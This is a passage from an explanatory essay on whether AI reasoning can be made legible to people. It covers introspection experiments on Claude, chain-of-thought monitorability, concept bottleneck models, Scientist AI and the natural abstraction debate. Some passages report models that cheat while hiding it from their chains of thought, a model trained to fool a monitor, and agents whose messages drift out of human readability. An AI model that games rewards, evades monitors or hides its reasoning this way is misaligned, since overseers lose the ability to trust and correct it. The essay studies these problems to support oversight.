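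The experiment also meets the standard Nisbett and Wilson set for people, which was that they explain themselves better than an outsider could. An outsider reading the conversation would see nothing about capital letters until Claude mentioned them, so Claude's successes can't come from general knowledge of what models or people tend to think.

### Disowning a word

Another experiment by Lindsey resembles the choice-blindness studies, in which people defended photographs they hadn't chosen. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply. In the next turn, Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's activations from before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional.

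Claude apparently judged whether it had meant to write the word by checking its earlier activations, whereas an outsider could have checked only the text. This ability is useful, but the researchers had tampered with those activations, so Claude was as wrong as the people who praised the wrong face.

### How much the injected thoughts prove

The experiment failed about four times in five even under the best conditions. Lindsey warns that the details in a successful report may be invented. For instance, when Claude described the injected pattern as "overly intense", the researchers could confirm that it had noticed something and named it correctly, but not that it had experienced or measured any intensity. Injected patterns also never occur in normal use, so the result may not apply to ordinary thoughts.

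*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), a replication, narrowed the finding further. It reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, also named the injected concept 20% of the time, so the ability doesn't require a large model. But the ability collapsed when the researchers changed the task slightly, for example by offering a choice of concepts. The model was better at judging how strong the injection was, choosing correctly among four levels up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model may therefore detect that something unusual is happening inside it without being able to tell reliably what it is.

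Lucie would need a different kind of report from her lender, because she wants to know whether her postcode caused the refusal. That is a question about a process, and answering it is much harder than recognising a single concept that a researcher has made unusually strong.

### Training models to describe themselves

Developers can try to train this ability. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion weights that at first identified injected concepts in 0.4% of trials. After training on examples of injections, it identified 85% of concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms in 60 control trials. This shows that the low rates in other models aren't a fixed limit, at least for a state as artificial as this one.

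Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained models to report something closer to what Lucie wants. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), they gave GPT-4o and a smaller version of it preferences by training them on examples of which home, loan or holiday to pick. The choices followed random weights for features such as natural light and quiet surroundings, but the examples never stated those weights. The researchers then asked the models how much each feature mattered to them. Their answers correlated at about 0.5 with the weights they actually used. Training the models on correct answers for some choices raised the correlation for others to about 0.75.

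Since the researchers chose the weights at random, the models couldn't have produced these reports from general knowledge about what people look for in a home. The training also improved the models' reports on decisions for which the researchers hadn't planted any preferences. But it required correct answers, which the researchers had because they had either planted the preferences or estimated them from many choices. Developers have no such answers for a hidden goal.

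Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid the need for correct answers by rewarding chains of thought that are informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information:

`I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)`

H(Y) is how uncertain a reader is about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is how uncertain they remain after seeing the chain C. Suppose Lucie's lender, run repeatedly on the same application, approves it half the time. The reader then starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the chain always reveals the decision, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the chain lets the reader guess right nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits remain, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the chain is the same stock phrases every time, the mutual information is 0.

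The method improved monitoring in all three tested models whose chains of thought had become less informative. Training had compressed one model's chains and taught another model to fool a monitor. In models without this problem, the method also made unsafe answers easier to predict from the chain. It uses no monitor during training, so it doesn't directly teach a model to fool one.

Informative chains can still be false. If the lender wrote "debts" every time it was about to refuse someone because of their postcode, the word would predict the refusal perfectly and get the full score, like the swapped words in a natural language autoencoder. The method therefore works better against empty chains than against misleading ones.

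### People and machines compared

A chain of thought is more like a person thinking aloud than like the explanations Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave. The shoppers had already chosen their stockings when the interviewer asked why. A model writes its chain before it answers, and on a hard problem the answer depends on the chain. For a long calculation, the chain may therefore be a better record of the model's reasoning than most people could give of their own.

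Models and people make similar mistakes when they explain their reasoning. Both tend to leave out influences that don't sound like good reasons, such as the position of the stockings or the order of the multiple-choice options, and both add convincing detail. But people usually report their own plans and feelings fairly well across many situations, whereas Claude reported its inner states correctly in a minority of trials, under conditions that suited the experiment.

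Machine reports are much easier to check than human ones. Researchers can delete a step from a model's chain of thought and see whether the answer changes, or plant a thought and ask the model about it, whereas the card trick with the photographs changed only what people saw. But training can make a model's reports less honest without improving its behaviour. By the end of the Gemini run, the model's solutions showed more signs of cheating while its chains of thought mentioned cheating less. A model that has learned which explanations its trainers reward can give good answers about itself for that reason alone, so researchers have to repeat the checks after each round of training. Lucie can't run the checks herself, so she depends on the bank or on a regulator with access to the model.

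## Systems built to reason in human concepts

Probes, lenses and translators all start with a model that nobody designed to be readable. Developers who take the strong reading seriously would instead choose concepts that people understand, then build a system that can reach an answer only through those concepts. Researchers have built such systems for x-rays and photographs, and more recently for language.

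### From an x-ray to concepts to an answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design and applied it to modern neural networks. A concept bottleneck model works like this:

1. People choose a list of concepts and label the training examples with them. For knee x-rays, the list might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.
2. A neural network, g, learns to turn an input x into one score for each concept.
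3. A second and usually much simpler part, f, learns to turn the scores into an answer. It never sees the input.
4. A person who disagrees with a score can replace it, and f recalculates the answer.

In symbols, the answer is `f(g(x))`. Suppose Lucie's lender has three concepts, each with a score from 0 to 1, and approves a loan if this total is above zero:

`total = −0.5 + 2 × (stable income) − 1 × (high debts) − 3 × (missed payments)`

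The network scores Lucie's bank statements 0.9 for stable income, 0.2 for high debts and 0.8 for missed payments. The total is −0.5 + 1.8 − 0.2 − 2.4 = −1.3, so the lender refuses the loan. A loan officer notices that the "missed" payment arrived one day late because of a bank holiday, and changes that score to 0. The total rises to 1.1 and Lucie gets her loan. If the officer had changed the debt score to 0 instead, the total would have been −1.1 and the lender would still have refused. Lucie learns which concept decided her case and what would have changed the outcome. Descriptions of activations did not help Claude predict such changes in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues.

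The network g is still opaque, though. The officer can see that it gave Lucie 0.8 for missed payments but not why, so people can understand the system only from the concepts onwards.

In the first experiments, on 36,369 knee x-rays with ten concepts, the best bottleneck models graded arthritis slightly more accurately than a standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the standard network 17.5%. Correcting just two concept scores cut the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. However, Koh and colleagues took the correct values from existing labels, which assumes that a user's corrections would always be right.

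The bottleneck also gave some protection against misleading cues. The researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The standard network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, compared with 48.2% for the best bottleneck models.

In these early models, correcting one concept left all the others unchanged. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) presents a version in which correcting one concept can change the others. The model sorts inputs into groups that tend to share concepts, and each correction changes how likely each group is. Suppose the model assigns equal probabilities to another applicant being in financial trouble and being secure. In the troubled group, 90% miss payments and 80% have high debts, compared with 10% and 20% in the secure group. The debt score starts at 0.5. When an officer confirms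 that the applicant has missed no payments, the probability of the troubled group falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 10%, and the debt score falls to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

Park's model identified the bird species correctly in 72.4% of photographs, compared with 67.3% for a plain bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the figures were 40.0% and 38.0%. These numbers can be compared with each other but not with those from 2020.

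### When a score carries more than its name

One of the x-ray models from 2020 graded x-rays slightly less accurately when researchers corrected its concept scores. Its training had put too much weight on the final grade relative to the concepts, so the scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

Researchers call it leakage when a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose Lucie's lender tends to give a score of 0.71 for stable income to people from her postcode and 0.74 to people with identical incomes from elsewhere. A loan officer would read both scores as "fairly stable". But f can learn to use the small difference to infer the postcode, and the lender's explanation would still list only acceptable concepts.

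*GlanceNets* (2022) describes a way to measure leakage using handwritten digits. Researchers train a network to recognise only the concepts "4" and "5". They then show it the other eight digits and train a classifier to tell odd from even using only its scores for 4 and 5. Since none of these pictures shows a 4 or a 5, the scores should be useless and the classifier should be right half the time. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports about 67% accuracy, probably because a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even very low scores help tell the digits apart.

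The obvious remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. Park tested this by giving each training picture the concept labels of some other picture and retraining the models. The shuffled labels contain no information about the pictures, so a model that relies on its concepts should fall to chance accuracy, which is 1% on CIFAR-100. The bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts did, and so did Park's own model. But a "label-free" model, which gets its concept scores from CLIP instead of human labels, was still right 65.3% of the time, almost as often as with the proper labels. The concept names that a person inspecting that model would see had almost nothing to do with its answers.

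Rounding may not remove leakage in every design, according to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage doesn't directly harm a model's performance, so ordinary accuracy tests can miss it and developers have to look for it deliberately.

### The price of an incomplete list

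*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and that a model confined to an incomplete list will be too inaccurate to use. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage named the right species 47.6% of the time, while a model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers reached 73.3%.

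People could still correct the second model, provided its training penalised mistakes it made when all 22 concepts were set to their true values. It also gave the most weight to nearly the same named concepts as the model without leakage. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five concepts or unnamed numbers with the largest weights. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, about the same overlap as between two training runs of the model without leakage.

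Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than an equally partial one from an inaccurate model. This is convincing for birds but less so for loans, because the extra accuracy comes from information that the concept names don't cover, and Lucie's bank could not rule out that this included her postcode. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate worry but regards them as a problem with neural networks in general. A bank that chose a bottleneck to avoid that problem would still have it.

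### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

For language, the list of concepts has to be far longer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from Guide Labs. There was too much training text to label by hand, so a program labelled about 11 billion passages with over 33,000 concepts, from broad ones such as sports to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting. In a small blind study, people rated how well names fitted the words typical of a concept. Machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people scored 3.50.

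Most of Steerling's layers work like those of any language model. Just before the model scores the possible next tokens, a "concept module" replaces the activation with a sum of three parts:

`h = k + u + ε`

Here k combines the patterns of up to 32 named concepts, u combines up to 128 patterns that the model learned without names, and ε is the remainder. Every token's score is then an exact sum of contributions from these three parts. If Steerling wrote "refuse" about Lucie's application, the bank could use this sum to calculate how much of that word's score came from a concept such as debt, but not to find out why the earlier layers had activated the concept.

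The named and unnamed patterns together account for about 88% of the size of the scores, but the contribution of the named ones alone can't be worked out from this figure. The model has three times as many unnamed patterns as named ones. The researchers also tried removing ε, which would have forced everything through the other two parts, but kept it because removing it hurt the model's abilities too much. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. Steerling at most partly meets the strong reading, and only in its last step.

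Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). These comparisons can't isolate the concept module's effect on performance, because the other models used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power and most have a different basic design. In a better test, the researchers trained smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small performance penalty that did not grow with scale. The module's share of the weights also shrinks, from about 89% in a model with 10 million weights to 4% in Steerling. Nobody has trained one of the largest models this way, so it is uncertain whether the penalty would stay small.

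People can steer Steerling by adding a concept's pattern to its activations. In an early test, this brought the concept into the text more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but writing quality fell from 1.59 to 0.97. After further training that included added patterns, the steered text scored 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. Correcting a concept in Steerling is possible, but it has more side effects than changing one number in Lucie's three-concept model.

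### Machines that think the way people do

A bottleneck makes a system's concepts human but doesn't determine how it arrives at them. In 2023 the AI safety company Conjecture proposed a more ambitious approach called cognitive emulation. A chess program built this way, for example, would play well by reasoning about the game as a strong human player does. Each part of the system could be a neural network or an ordinary program rather than a simulation of the brain, provided it did the job of the corresponding step in human thinking and had no unexpected side effects.

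Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why. It accepted that useful systems would need some, but wanted developers to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. A lending system built this way might have separate parts for reading payslips, calculating repayments and judging risk, with a record of which parts nobody fully understood. Developers could then predict the limits of the whole system and keep its abilities within the human range, which laws and institutions have long dealt with. As a test, Conjecture suggested that such machines should be able to replace the people in any organisation or procedure without drastically changing how it behaves.

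One commenter on the proposal questioned how reassuring that experience is, because companies consist of human-level minds and some companies are racing to build dangerous AI. The limits on ability may also be easy to remove. Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, said in an interview that someone could probably make such a system superhuman just by changing some variables, and that its safety case would then fail.

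It is also hard to find out what the human reasons are. Conjecture itself counts much of human intuition as Magic. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, loan officers asked how they judge risk will often give a plausible theory instead of the real process, and a machine built on that theory would not be emulating them. Conjecture also expected its approach to be slower than the usual one. It compared its own approach to Deep Blue, a chess computer that needed a great deal of specialised human work, and the usual one to AlphaZero, which learned by itself and played far better.

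Conjecture withheld most technical details because competitors were racing to build more powerful AI. As a result, outsiders had no design to test. By the end of 2024, the company was describing its aim as "cognitive software", in which developers break tasks into steps they can write down and check. No working cognitive emulation appears to have reached the public, and the idea still has no measured results.

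### Scientist AI

In 2025, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed another way to make an AI's reasoning understandable by design. Their Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions about it, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. Its hidden variables would be explicit statements that can be true or false, which would let it distinguish what someone wrote from what is true. For example, if a database lists a missed payment, the system would treat the listing as an observation and "Lucie missed a payment" as a possible explanation for it.

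The system would generate many possible explanations of its data, give each a probability, and average over them when it answers a question:

`P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | explanation) × P(explanation | data)`

Suppose 10% of applicants have missed a payment, and the database lists it for 90% of them. It also wrongly lists a missed payment for 2% of the others. Lucie's entry is either correct, with a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or a mistake, with a weight of 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The probability that she missed a payment is 0.09 / 0.108, or about 83%. If people who have missed a payment default 30% of the time and others 5%, her chance of default is 0.83 × 30% + 0.17 × 5%, or about 26%. A system that kept only the most likely explanation would output 30%, with no indication that the database might be wrong.

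Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail. Before another AI acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough.

Nobody can list every explanation for everything, so a neural network would have to generate explanations and estimate the sum over them. People could read the statements but might not understand the network that produces them. Leakage is a risk here too, because training has to ensure that the variable labelled "Lucie missed a payment" actually means that. It is also easier to guarantee that the system has no goals than that nobody will use it to pursue their own. A user could ask which action would most probably achieve an aim, carry it out, and ask again.

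The 2025 proposal was a plan rather than a trained system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to develop it. Researchers won't know how much accuracy and speed it would lose until they can compare a full version with ordinary models.

### Does legibility have to cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasoned that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself. She also called it a myth that accuracy always requires opacity. When data come as a table with meaningful columns, simple models often do as well as complicated ones. For example, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as the American reoffending tool with up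 to 137 variables.

Rudin's explanation is that many models usually fit noisy data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. This applies almost directly to Lucie's case, because income, debts and payment history are already columns in a table. In a 2018 competition on home-loan data, Rudin's team entered a fully readable model that was about as accurate as the opaque alternatives. A bank therefore needs a good reason to use a language model for the same kind of decision.

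The argument applies less well to images and text. In a table, people have already sorted the data into concepts. With pixels or words, a neural network must first extract the concepts, and how it does so remains opaque in concept bottleneck models and in Steerling. The knee x-rays came closest to Rudin's case, because radiologists already grade arthritis from a short list of signs. With birds, the amount of accuracy lost depended on how complete the list of concepts was. No list is complete for language, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a fixed set of concepts may discard information the task needs. Steerling avoids much of that loss, but only by keeping some unnamed parts.

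Having many good models to choose from may not help much here either. A short set of rules can match a complicated model when what the rules leave out is mostly noise, but a general language model has to store a vast number of facts and patterns that are not noise. An equally good, more readable model might still exist, but it would be too large for anyone to read through.

There is little evidence either way for agents, which take many actions in a row. Steerling solved 8.5% of the problems on a standard coding test before instruction training, so its results provide almost no evidence about systems that work on a program for hours. Agents also meet situations their designers didn't foresee, where a fixed list of concepts is most likely to be incomplete.

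Besides any loss of accuracy, building these systems takes extra labour. Koh and colleagues needed human labels for their training examples, and Guide Labs had to build a labelling system before it could train its model. For a narrow decision, that work may be worth it. Lucie's bank could let a language model read her documents and fill in a short table, have an officer check the entries, and leave the decision to a formula that everyone can read. The model could still misread a payslip, but the table would have no column for the model's opaque judgement of her postcode, so that judgement would not affect the decision.

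## Whether human concepts can fit what a machine represents

A table of income, debts and missed payments works for Lucie's bank because bankers already have those concepts. A more capable system might make predictions using concepts that nobody has. Developers who followed the strong reading would then have to limit the system to what people already understand, and the middle reading would fail wherever no faithful translation exists. People who raise this objection can agree that it would be good to understand a machine's inner workings, but they doubt that it will stay possible.

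### Natural abstraction

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed, the way the world is structured makes some concepts more useful for prediction than others. A tree's trunk, branches and roots grow, burn and die together, so anyone trying to predict what will happen in a forest saves effort by treating them as one thing. If this holds generally, minds with very different designs should end up with mostly the same concepts, and people should recognise many of the ones they find in a machine.

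In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) uses the hypothesis to explain a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is far more pessimistic. Yudkowsky had written that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". Wentworth works out what would follow if this is right.

In the extreme case, a faithful translation of a concept such as "human being" into the machine's own terms would be too long to fit inside the machine. Nobody could then give the machine human values or get it to follow instructions as people meant them. If its goal were to keep humans around, it would keep whatever matched its own concept of humans, and might replace us with something that matched equally well but took fewer resources. Interpretability tools, however much researchers improved them, would find only rough correlations that failed in new situations.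 Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would be a reasonable forecast in such a world, and gives Yudkowsky's view of machine concepts a 10–20% chance of being basically correct. If natural abstraction holds, most human concepts have a reasonably short translation, and all of these approaches might still work.

### Trees and betrayal

In a more moderate reply beneath the post, a commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky writes that finding thoughts about electrons inside an AI wouldn't be surprising. The commenter expects larger differences in concepts about actions, and the largest in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own makeup. For example, people call a problem easy to understand when it takes them little effort. An AI may have nothing like effort, and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them.

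"Tree" and "betrayal" differ in a similar way. A machine can learn what a tree is by studying trees. To learn what betrayal is, it has to learn what people expect of friends, colleagues and banks, and what they would mind. If Lucie's bank sold her payslips to an advertiser, the sale would be a betrayal because of what she expected of the bank, not because of anything in the file transfer itself. The line between the two kinds of concept is not sharp, though. One commenter on Wentworth's post listed marriage alongside apples and gluons as a concept that isn't reflective, but another pointed out that a priest may say a divorced couple were never married when other people would say they were.

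Safety depends more on concepts like betrayal, because the most important instructions rely on them. People want an AI not to deceive or manipulate them, to respect their consent, and to be corrigible, which means accepting correction and shutdown. Developers can correct a system's slightly wrong concept of a tree because it will lead to false predictions about trees, but a system whose concept of betrayal differs slightly from ours could predict events perfectly well and still betray people.

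Another commenter makes a good argument for optimism even here. Human values depend on human minds, but so does human behaviour, and anything that predicts people well has to model what they value. This applies strongly to language models, whose training text includes a great deal about betrayal. But the commenter also says that a system can represent human values without sharing them. A fraudster, for example, can understand betrayal very well and still betray people. In his apparent reply, Yudkowsky places more of the disagreement in whether developers can aim a system at the goal they intend, even when it has the right concept.

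Optimists also expect some parts of a machine to be easier to read than others. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay that relies on natural abstraction, predicts that an AI's model of the world will contain recognisable concepts, but calls the insides of its heuristics and learned objectives "totally incomprehensible and ad-hoc". It proposes reading only the world model, finding a concept such as corrigibility there, and directing the AI at it. On this view, beliefs would be much easier to record in Chalmers's thought log than goals.

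*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that everyday concepts such as dogs and chairs will stay familiar, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. It expects AGI to learn alien concepts in fundamental science and specialised activities. People have replaced most of the ancient Greeks' concepts of physics, but not their concept of a dog. New concepts take computing power to develop and use, but this matters less as systems become more powerful.

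### Do different models agree about what is alike?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind what we perceive. To test the hypothesis, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then measured how far the models agreed about which items were alike. The measure works like this:

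1. Take one picture and its caption.
2. Find the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly to that picture.
3. Find the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to that caption.
4. Count how many of the ten pictures belong to one of the ten captions, and divide by ten.
5. Repeat this for every picture and average the results.

In symbols, with V and L for the two sets of nearest neighbours and k for their size, the score is the average of:

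`|V ∩ L| / k`

Suppose two of the vision model's ten nearest neighbours for a photograph of a beach have captions that are among the language model's ten. That photograph scores 0.2. Identical neighbours would score 1, and random ones about 0.01, because there were 1,024 photograph-caption pairs.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations tended to match those of vision models. A separate comparison of 78 vision models found that those able to do more tasks represented pictures more similarly to one another. But the highest match between language and vision models was only 0.16, meaning that they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

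They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove that certain models converge in an idealised world. These models learn to tell things that occur together from things that don't, and end up with this measure of similarity:

`similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + constant`

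Suppose snow appears in 10% of scenes, skis in 2%, and both in 1.5%. Snow and skis then appear together 0.015 / (0.1 × 0.02) = 7.5 times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of 7.5 is about 2. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures and text, so both models learn the same similarities.

Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and betrayal is just as hard to photograph. The proof therefore applies better to concepts such as trees, which are easy to photograph. But one of their results is encouraging for concepts that depend on people. In models trained only on text, the similarities between colours were much like those people see.

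### How close the agreement is

Using only 1,024 pairs made agreement easier to reach. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions of pictures, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model might pick a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score for one such pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop.

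Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100–250 words. Agreement also levelled off among recent language models as their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge rose.

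In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can score as more similar on these measures just because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the models still matched in which items were neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods were coarse, since each contained ten of about a thousand items, or about 1% of the collection.

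Results from the autumn of 2026 are mixed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compared 204 pairs of models and found that agreement weakened as the test required the models' similarities between items to match more closely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange the possible tests in a hierarchy, with the hypothesis's claim at the top and its evidence near the bottom. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that more capable language models still agree better with vision models than less capable ones do, including among newer models, if the captions are clean and informative. However, language and vision models agree far less than models of the same kind do.

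Part of the gap may come from how language models are trained. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models trained separately on pictures and on text will learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both kinds of data show the same world and the training examples relate the same states of it. A text model with 109 million weights, trained on the basis of this result, matched the representations of vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size did. Predicting the next token therefore seems an inefficient way to learn a shared representation.

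Even if two machines represented everything in the same way, that wouldn't prove that people could understand them, because both could have a concept that no human has. Huh and colleagues also warn that developers often try to make AI resemble human thinking, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

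Chess offers a more direct test because AlphaZero learned the game by playing itself, without training on human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns linked to planned sequences of moves, preferring patterns that involved as few numbers as possible. They kept a pattern only if it was both teachable and new. It was teachable if another AI system that lacked the concept could learn it from examples. It was new if the researchers could rebuild it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions and those from human games along 7,857, which left some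 room for new concepts.

The grandmasters first worked without help on puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The share of answers that matched AlphaZero's rose from 0% to 42% for one player, from 33% to 58% for another, from 25% to 42% for a third and from 38% to 44% for the fourth.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, which weakened the opponent's king and allowed a queen sacrifice several moves later. The grandmaster had placed the bishop on a more natural square and, after seeing the solution, called AlphaZero's move "clever". In another puzzle, AlphaZero advanced the pawns near its own king, a plan the grandmaster described as "not natural". Players know the parts of both plans but seldom combine them this way.

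The study is good evidence that a machine can have concepts that experts lack and that some of these are learnable, but it can't show how many are. Each percentage comes from only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain is a single extra puzzle, and the later puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group tried both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The researchers had also discarded the concepts that another machine could not learn. Their students were among the best players in the world, so Lucie might need years of study to follow the same lesson.

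The grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero's moves more often, which is what the weak reading requires. It is harder to tell whether they now had AlphaZero's concept or a human approximation of it. Some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a different one, which suggests that old habits sometimes kept them from using the new idea.

### The search for concepts nobody has

AlphaZero's plans were unfamiliar, but people could follow them once they saw them. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these "xeno-representations", from the Greek word for foreign.

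Part of their argument is about how many properties a network's states could have. A network of ten neurons that can each be on or off has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Any set of these states counts as a possible property, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. If activations could vary continuously, there would be more properties than finite descriptions, by a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor. Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so every property has a description in principle, but most of these descriptions would be far too long to use.

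The counting argument doesn't show that any model uses a concept people can't grasp. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these properties are arbitrary and play no role in how the model works, and that only experiments can show which ones it uses. The same argument would apply to a human brain, yet people often describe each other's thoughts well enough.

They make a stronger point about how researchers search. Probes and the Jacobian lens can find only what people already have labels or words for, which leaves out most of the variance in Claude's activations. Researchers usually judge even methods that don't start from human concepts by whether people can name what the methods find. So the familiar concepts that researchers keep finding may reflect their tools more than the models. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Enrico Fermi's puzzle about why we see no aliens in such a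 large universe.

As a remedy, they suggest identifying a state before interpreting it. Researchers would look for a pattern that recurs across many contexts, change it to see whether the model's behaviour changes in a specific way, and only then ask what it means. If the effect stayed the same across contexts but every label fitted badly, the pattern would be a candidate for a state that human concepts don't fit. They have not yet tried this. Their examples are openly hypothetical. In one, a feature responds to a false promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a legal exception that reverses a rule. "Broken expectation" roughly covers all three, but the model might be tracking something more exact.

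The closest thing to evidence comes from earlier experiments the paper reviews, in which AI agents started with human language and then trained on a task together. When trainers rewarded only success at the task, the agents' messages drifted away from ordinary language. So useful communication doesn't automatically stay readable, although an unfamiliar code can still express ordinary ideas.

### Aligning humans with ants

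People can't give an example of a concept they are unable to have. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer avoids this problem by putting humans in the place of the superior intelligence. Through seven short memoirs by the humans, he imagines that ants have made humans serve them. The humans are supposed to do what ants would want, as understood through the ants' own concepts. Conitzer wants to know what success would look like, not whether ants could achieve it.

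In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. When a disease kills the ants, nobody can help, because the humans have only ever done tasks that ants understand. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters across much of the land, release them next to colonies, and then kill them. The ants would hate this arrangement if they understood it, but they can't form the concept of an anteater farm.

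Stricter limits prevent the farms, but they also prevent most of the help. In one memoir, humans may only give the ants information, as Bengio's Scientist AI would do for people. The humans can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection. In another, humans may take only actions that ants recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal. Humans later treat the anthill as sacred and fill other planets with laboratories to protect it. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and puts some ants on spaceships travelling near the speed of light.

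The memoirs make a good case that human concepts would be a poor guide for an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. They also show how requiring legible actions can do harm, since the ants that allowed only recognisable help died of a curable disease. But Conitzer assumes a gap this large and gives little evidence that AI will reach it. Conitzer suggests that many alignment researchers may have more modest systems in mind, such as an AI that is far better than people at some things but not at everything.

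The comparison with ants also leaves out advantages that people have. Ants have no writing, science or teachers, so they can't spend years learning what a farm is. Language models also learn from human writing, whereas people didn't learn to think from anything ants produced. Conitzer grants that people may still learn a great deal with help from AI but sees no reason to be confident that they can understand everything important. Quantum physics, which still lacks a good intuitive explanation after a century, may already be near the limit of what people can understand.

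### New words for a machine's concepts

People regularly coin words for things they have just learned to notice. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words for machine concepts too. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people, so they don't count on the two converging.

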